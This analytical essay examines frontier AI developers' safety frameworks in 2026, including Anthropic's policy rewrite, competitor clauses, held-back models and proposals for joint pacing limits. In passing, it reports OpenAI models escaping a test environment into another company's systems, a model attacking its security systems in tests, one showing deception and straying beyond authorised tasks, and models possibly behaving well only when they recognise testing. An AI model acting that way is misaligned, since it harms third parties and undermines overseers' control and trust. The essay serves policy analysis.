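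One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had read the earlier policy as unconditional and considered the change "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe its promise was binding and did not correct them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

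Williams and Freund were less worried by the loss itself, because the promise had always been conditional and they had thought an actual pause unlikely. They first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the risk its models added. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures.

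Williams and Freund still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps from regulators. A Risk Report in which the company admits to high risk and explains why it is going ahead will probably attract less. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argue that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation.

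Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Karnofsky replies to similar complaints that the revision took a year of work, which hardly suggests that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. The long revision is some evidence of internal resistance to large changes, but outsiders have no way to enforce that resistance.

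### Amodei's reply and the November statement

The argument resumed in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published nine complaints about Anthropic, which are reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin criticized Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop, and said a separate compliance document contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. He also objected to a bill Anthropic drafted that would have overridden parts of state law.

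Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the policy change and the compliance document as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. More broadly, he argued that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful development is possible so that others follow, and that this works much better if Anthropic is among the leading developers. He listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including its strict biology filters and its support for California's Senate Bill 53. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, adds that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control.

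These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. The biology filters are especially relevant because they annoy some customers and Anthropic kept them when it rewrote the policy. But Calvin's complaint was about what Anthropic had bound itself to do. A company can make many careful decisions and still be free to make a careless one when it matters most. It may also pause without having promised to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

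On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, made a harsher criticism in its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced a public statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter. By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

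The number of signatories shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's position, but adds little to the argument about the policy. The signatories mainly object to building such systems at all, and their accusation would also apply to a developer that had kept the old promise but not yet reached a threshold. The accusation also conflicts directly with Amodei's strategy, because his "race to the top" requires Anthropic to stay near the front. The two sides disagree about whether a careful leader makes other developers safer or only makes them hurry.

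### How close this comes to a ratchet

In a ratchet, a rival crosses a threshold, a developer cites that crossing when it lowers its own requirement, and the next decision starts from the lower requirement. Anthropic's rewrite lowered a requirement, though only for future models. It also partly cited rivals, because Anthropic's reasons included what competitors would probably do if it paused. But Anthropic named no competitor that had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet happened. It was acting on an expectation, much as Koessler and colleagues had warned companies might if they counted rivals' future models.

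Expected competition was only one reason for the revision. Karnofsky describes it as mainly a correction of design flaws, some of which would exist without any rivals. A company alone in the market would still have struggled to secure its models against governments within two years, though it could more easily have waited. Karnofsky concedes that a slowdown might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same. Competition therefore explains the end of the promise to pause better than it explains the new security goals.

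In one respect, the new policy is harder for a rival to weaken. The 2024 competitor clause could have let Anthropic lower the protections it added for Claude Opus 4 once a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve those protections whatever others do. A fixed minimum like this would have stopped Birch from lowering its standards as far as its rival did. Appendix A also gives Anthropic a way to raise its standards again, which the 2024 clause lacked.

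But companies across an industry can lower their requirements because they expect others to, even if nobody has crossed a threshold. In the example from Askell and colleagues' model with a liability law, being responsible is worth 3p to a company and cutting corners is worth p + 1, where p is the chance that the other company is responsible. If Birch thinks p is 0.6, being responsible is worth 1.8 and cutting corners 1.6, so it stays responsible. Suppose Alder then announces that it will no longer promise to pause, and Birch's estimate falls to 0.4. Being responsible is now worth 1.2 and cutting corners 1.4, so Birch cuts corners even though Alder has not released anything dangerous.

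How much this applies to Anthropic depends on what its competitors believed beforehand. Karnofsky does not think any leading developer would have paused for long because of such a policy. If competitors agreed with him, they already thought a long pause unlikely and learned little from the announcement. If they had taken Anthropic's promise seriously, the announcement may have changed their expectations a good deal. Karnofsky also argues that dropping the promise at the last moment, with a dangerous model ready, would have sent a worse signal. That seems right, because a company that used its competitor clause under pressure would have shown others that they could do the same.

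### The effect on other companies

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if Anthropic now considered a promise to pause unrealistic, they could say the same. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If that is right, its example could presumably also help to undo such commitments.

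Karnofsky also expects and hopes that other companies will imitate Anthropic. He would like them to publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps, and thinks outsiders could then compare the documents and put pressure on companies with poor ones. Williams and Freund share the hope, but note that a company could copy only the part of Anthropic's change that eases its own obligations, by dropping its promise to pause without adopting the new reports.

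Williams and Freund wrote in the first weeks after the rewrite and named no company that had done this, so their concern is a forecast. Confirming it would require comparing each company's framework before and after February 2026. If Meta removed its promise to stop development at its critical threshold, or xAI raised its numerical limit on answers to restricted questions, the change would be easy to see. A change at Google, Microsoft or Amazon could be harder to spot, because each could apply its existing comparisons with other models or tools more loosely without editing the text.

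Google revised its framework in April 2026, less than ten weeks after Anthropic, but the timing alone does not show that Google was following Anthropic, even if the new framework is weaker. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If Google relaxed a commitment for that reason, it might have done so without Anthropic's example. Better evidence would be a company citing Anthropic's decision when it dropped a promise, or internal records showing that the company had planned to keep the promise before Anthropic's change in February.

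## Held-back models and proposals for joint limits, April to December 2026

In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic kept a new model off general sale because the model was unusually good at hacking. OpenAI delayed parts of its Astra model in August for a similar reason, and in September it shelved a successor. There is no sign that either company used a rival's model to justify releasing its own with less protection. By the end of November, both companies were calling for limits that would bind every leading developer at the same time.

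### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic gave the April model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to use in securing their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding those flaws.

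That lead makes Anthropic's restraint a weaker test of the ratchet than it first appears. In February, OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, one level below its top threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But if Mythos was months ahead, an attacker whom Anthropic refused could not have found equal help elsewhere, so Anthropic could not have used the argument in Birch's memo. Race models also predict more caution from a developer with a comfortable lead.

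On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general sale. By waiting, it had given up about two months of wider sales. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic does not appear to have justified the release by pointing to a competitor. Someone reportedly found a way past the safeguards, but Anthropic did hold the model back until it had protections, which is what safety frameworks are meant to ensure.

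### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

That summer, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

OpenAI soon had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

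OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, such as running Astra. OpenAI has to pay for monitoring in every later run, even after the pause ends, while a competitor that does not monitor its models saves that money.

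OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI, Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a test led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

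OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests designed to get around its training, up from 59% for Sol, and separate filters would catch some of the requests it didn't refuse. In tests modelled on the breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. That result may be less reassuring than it looks, since a model can behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

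At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

*Path to Astra* names no rival model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 nearly three months earlier, and OpenAI could have tried to argue that attackers already had similar help, either under its framework's formal competitor clause or in the ordinary review of whether safeguards are sufficient. It argued instead that its own protections were good enough. This is better evidence against a ratchet than the silences of 2025, because OpenAI gave detailed reasons for an expensive decision when it could have cited a rival's model.

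But the circumstances were unusual. A company that has just broken into someone else's systems would look bad if it cited a competitor to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI would also have had to confirm rigorously that Fable 5 was comparable and less protected, and Fable 5's safeguards made that doubtful.

OpenAI also had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as sufficient. In April 2025 it had not yet specified safeguards for Critical capability, and it seems to have worked out many of them while Astra was on hold. Only 25 days passed between the first warning and the finding that the model was safe enough to release. A developer that sets its standard when its model is nearly finished has a strong incentive to set it low. In OpenAI's favour, the requirements became stricter and it stopped work to meet them.

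### The unfinished rewrite of OpenAI's framework

The latest published version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be version 2, from April 2025. If so, the competitor clause remains in force. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge using the clause, and it has made no known announcement of doing so.

OpenAI is replacing its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, and described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that by August OpenAI considered the framework too narrow and no longer a good fit for the systems it was building. On 28 September the company was still working on a way to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

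The September guidelines would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue training. Before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run, staff should have structured documents that argue, with evidence, that it is safe.

In the first section's example, Cedar kept its published text but applied it more loosely. OpenAI also kept its text but, at least for Astra, applied stricter rules than it had written down. Outsiders have as little power to enforce OpenAI's unwritten rules as Cedar's. Until OpenAI adds the Astra requirements to its framework, reviewers of the next model can ask for less without amending anything. That revision would also be the obvious time to delete or widen the competitor clause.

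### GPT-6.1 Astra and the doubts of staff

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) adds that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision seems to have delayed the company by about a month.

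A rival's model would have been a poor excuse for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, because an assistant that deceives its users harms them whatever other companies sell. The case shows that OpenAI will discard a finished product over safety, but it is a weak test of the reasoning behind competitor clauses.

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.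 Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's reply points to a gap in thresholds that apply mainly at release. A model that nobody outside the company can use does not help a terrorist, but it can still escape or help build its successor faster. Rivals also cannot see it. OpenAI's competitor clause covers systems that another developer has built but not released, so a report like this one could tempt a company to assume the worst about its competitors, even though the report would fall well short of the rigorous confirmation the clause requires.

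### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives two main reasons for the delay of at least six weeks, better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

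One commenter on that page pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. That may set the company back more than the delay, since those researchers will not be working on the next product when training resumes.

Anthropic's policy probably did not require any of this. Under Appendix A, Anthropic must wait only if it has a clear lead or strong evidence that every close rival is careful, and Amodei was describing a close race. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes wait without having promised to. It also bears on Holden Karnofsky's prediction in February that a company that paused without proof of danger would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors did not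 appear to punish the company, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

| Decision in 2026 | Stated reason | Main cost | What rivals had released | Rival cited to justify a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | A leap in hacking ability | About two months of general sales | OpenAI's High-rated models, probably weaker | Not applicable |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, June | Safeguards now in place | Some requests go to a weaker model | OpenAI's High-rated models | No sign of it |
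| OpenAI delays and then releases Astra, August and September | The breach and the Critical threshold; then sufficient safeguards | A two-week pause, a longer hold on the largest run, and constant monitoring | Fable 5 | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | About a month | Fable 5 | Not applicable |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks | GPT-6.2 Astra | Not applicable |

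Only two of these five decisions ended in a release, so only those two could have shown a developer using a rival as an excuse. The other three show that developers could still hold back a model despite competition, but not how long either company would do so if a competitor pulled ahead.

### From separate pauses to a shared limit

In an open letter described by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler went further in September, after Anthropic had announced some temporary changes to its own pace. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

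On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and offered to begin a voluntary effort "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Two days later, it was reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

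*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, proposes a three-step plan. The first step is for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. The third is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

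Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same, calling the evaluators a great idea (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By 16 November OpenAI had begun a pilot with four outside organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This looks like a ratchet running upwards. One developer raised its practice, and a second cited that as it raised its own, acting on its promise within about two months. It is too early to know whether the pilot will become the baseline for later decisions.

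Amodei thinks such imitation is common. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says it happens partly through recruitment, when new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Amodei also concedes that leading the race speeds it up.

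### Two proposals on the same day

Part 2 of Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November. It proposes a law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the leading developers. OpenAI published its own proposal within hours.

| | Amodei's speed limit | OpenAI's capability limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it would restrict | How soon a new model may help to build a better one | How far AI may exceed human abilities |
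| Proposed figure | At first 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend | None yet |
| How a developer could proceed | Wait until the period ends | Show that safeguards are adequate at each threshold |
| First voluntary step | A 14-day wait | Publishing a measure of its models' progress |

Amodei's limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Amodei does not think fully automatic self-improvement is possible yet but expects it may be soon. Under the proposed law, developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models until the wait was over. Anthropic will try a shorter wait, in which it will not use each model that advances the frontier in research to improve capabilities for 14 days after training it. The wait could grow over time, according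 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. They want limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people that can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

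That flexibility could bring back the problem of a moving baseline. The limit would hardly move if "human abilities" means what people can do unaided, but if it includes what they can do with the latest AI, every release would make people more capable and so raise the permitted level for the next one.

### How a joint limit changes the incentives

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose Birch and Cedar are each about to train a more capable model and could first spend six weeks on security. The invented values below show Birch's possible results, and Cedar's would mirror them.

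| | Cedar waits | Cedar trains at once |
|---|---|---|
| Birch waits | 3 | −5 |
| Birch trains at once | 5 | 0 |

If both wait, each loses some sales but gains more from a safer industry. If Birch waits alone, it loses customers to Cedar. Training immediately is better for Birch in both columns, so without an agreement both companies train and each get 0 instead of the 3 they would get by both waiting.

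Now suppose they agree to wait and admit inspectors. If Birch trains early, the inspectors catch it with probability d. If they catch it, Cedar starts training too, which leaves Birch with 0. Cheating is therefore worth 5 × (1 − d) to Birch, while keeping the agreement is worth 3, so Birch keeps it if d is above 40%. The agreement can survive without a fine, but a fine would let it survive with weaker inspection.

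The companies' own offers show the same difference. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. OpenAI also argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis. Under common rules, each company would know what its rivals had to do and would no longer have to guess at their safeguards, as Birch guessed at Alder's.

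A joint limit can also make the race closer. If only the most advanced model has to wait, competitors can catch up with its developer, and a smaller lead gives that developer more reason to cut precautions. The limit would then have to hold until the danger had passed, because lifting it early would leave several companies level.

### A common measure

A shared limit needs a measure that every company applies in the same way. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text:

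perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation one chance in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives it one chance in four has a perplexity of 4.

The score appeals to anyone worried about ratchets because a rival's release does not change it. If companies agreed on a limit of 4, a model scoring 3.9 would breach it no matter how many other models already scored below 4. The companies would need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data, because otherwise a model could score well from memory.

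Perplexity is a poor measure of dangerous abilities that come from later training. A model can learn to break into computers through reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused in August, without getting better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI sensibly proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, but each added test gives companies another result to dispute.

Amodei's waiting period needs less measurement, since anyone with access can check when training ended. But someone still has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier". A company could train a series of slightly better models and claim that none of them advances the frontier, much as Birch could split one risky release into three.

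### Seeing inside rival companies

In the worked example, the agreement held only if inspectors caught more than 40% of violations. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is using a new model in its own research, so Amodei's wait is almost impossible to verify from public information. This is the main reason for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

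The four organisations in OpenAI's pilot are Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, which Amodei names as an example of a suitable evaluator. An evaluator with access to several companies could confirm to each that the others were complying, without revealing how their models work. This would make companies less likely to underestimate each other's safeguards. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to accuse it. OpenAI's arrangements include rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but their value will become clear only when an evaluator finds something the company does not want published.

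### Developers outside the agreement

Suppose Alder stays out of the agreement between Birch and Cedar, takes customers from both while they wait, and builds an equally dangerous model. Waiting together might then leave Birch and Cedar with −1 each. In that case, both would do better by training even if they trusted each other completely, so perfect inspection would not keep them in the agreement.

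Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, a six-month lead would disappear after two model generations and a 12-month lead after four. Amodei's plan therefore calls for both talks with China and continued limits on chip exports, which are meant to preserve the lead.

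Lehane wants federal safety rules to apply to a handful of well-funded companies, and to leave out startups and most open-weight models. An agreement with fewer members is easier to reach and inspect. But Lehane also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier. A limit defined by capability would have to cover those developers once their models reached it, or it would hold back only its original members.

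### Room under competition law

Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to delay products, because such agreements usually harm customers. A safety motive may not excuse them. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Companies can avoid the problem by acting separately and hoping that others follow, as happened with embedded evaluators. That works for measures that cost little, but with expensive ones each company again faces the prisoner's dilemma. A law imposing the same wait on every company would make an agreement between them unnecessary, and would bind those unwilling to agree. OpenAI seems to favour a mixture. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described pacing as collective action by companies combined with government measures that shift incentives and help with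 monitoring. It promised concrete proposals soon.

### How much time the first steps buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay. Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is this small because Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors do not stop.

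AI Futures' earlier post *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. By that standard, Anthropic's delay achieves almost nothing. But the estimate measures only time, and the delay could reduce risk without moving the date if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build more powerful AI, was scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits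 would then delay that level by at most 84 days, since Anthropic can keep using its older models for the same research.

Amodei's own figures support part of this criticism. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Over six generations, the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time he described. The voluntary version would add less than three months. It may be most useful as a trial, because it will show whether a company can separate capabilities research from safety research well enough for an evaluator to check.

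### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that the companies want limits because limits would protect them. In June, when Anthropic first said that the world should have the option of a pause, Reece (2026) argued in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a company with billions of dollars coming in would keep its revenue while its competitors stopped advancing. On 1 December, InfoQ quoted a commenter who accused Anthropic of seeking a bank-style federal charter and OpenAI of begging for a freeze before it ran out of money. The commenter thought both companies wanted to avoid competing with Google, open models and China.

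A pause may also cost a company less than it appears to, because chips not used for training can serve customers. OpenAI was short of chips in September. Siddiqui reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because of heavy demand for Astra.

Some details don't fit the accusation well. OpenAI's proposal would exempt the startups that a dominant company might most want to burden. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. But Anthropic drafted a bill that would have overridden parts of state law, so what it supports in Congress is worth watching as well as what Amodei writes.

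Companies that join a joint limit out of self-interest may still keep it, since they keep agreements that benefit them more than cheating would. The concern is that they will choose a limit that barely constrains them. For example, a leading company might accept a cap just above its current model, which would stop others from overtaking it and require nothing new of the leader. OpenAI has not yet said where its first threshold would be. If it chose a level that its own unreleased models had already passed, it would have to stop and show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing.
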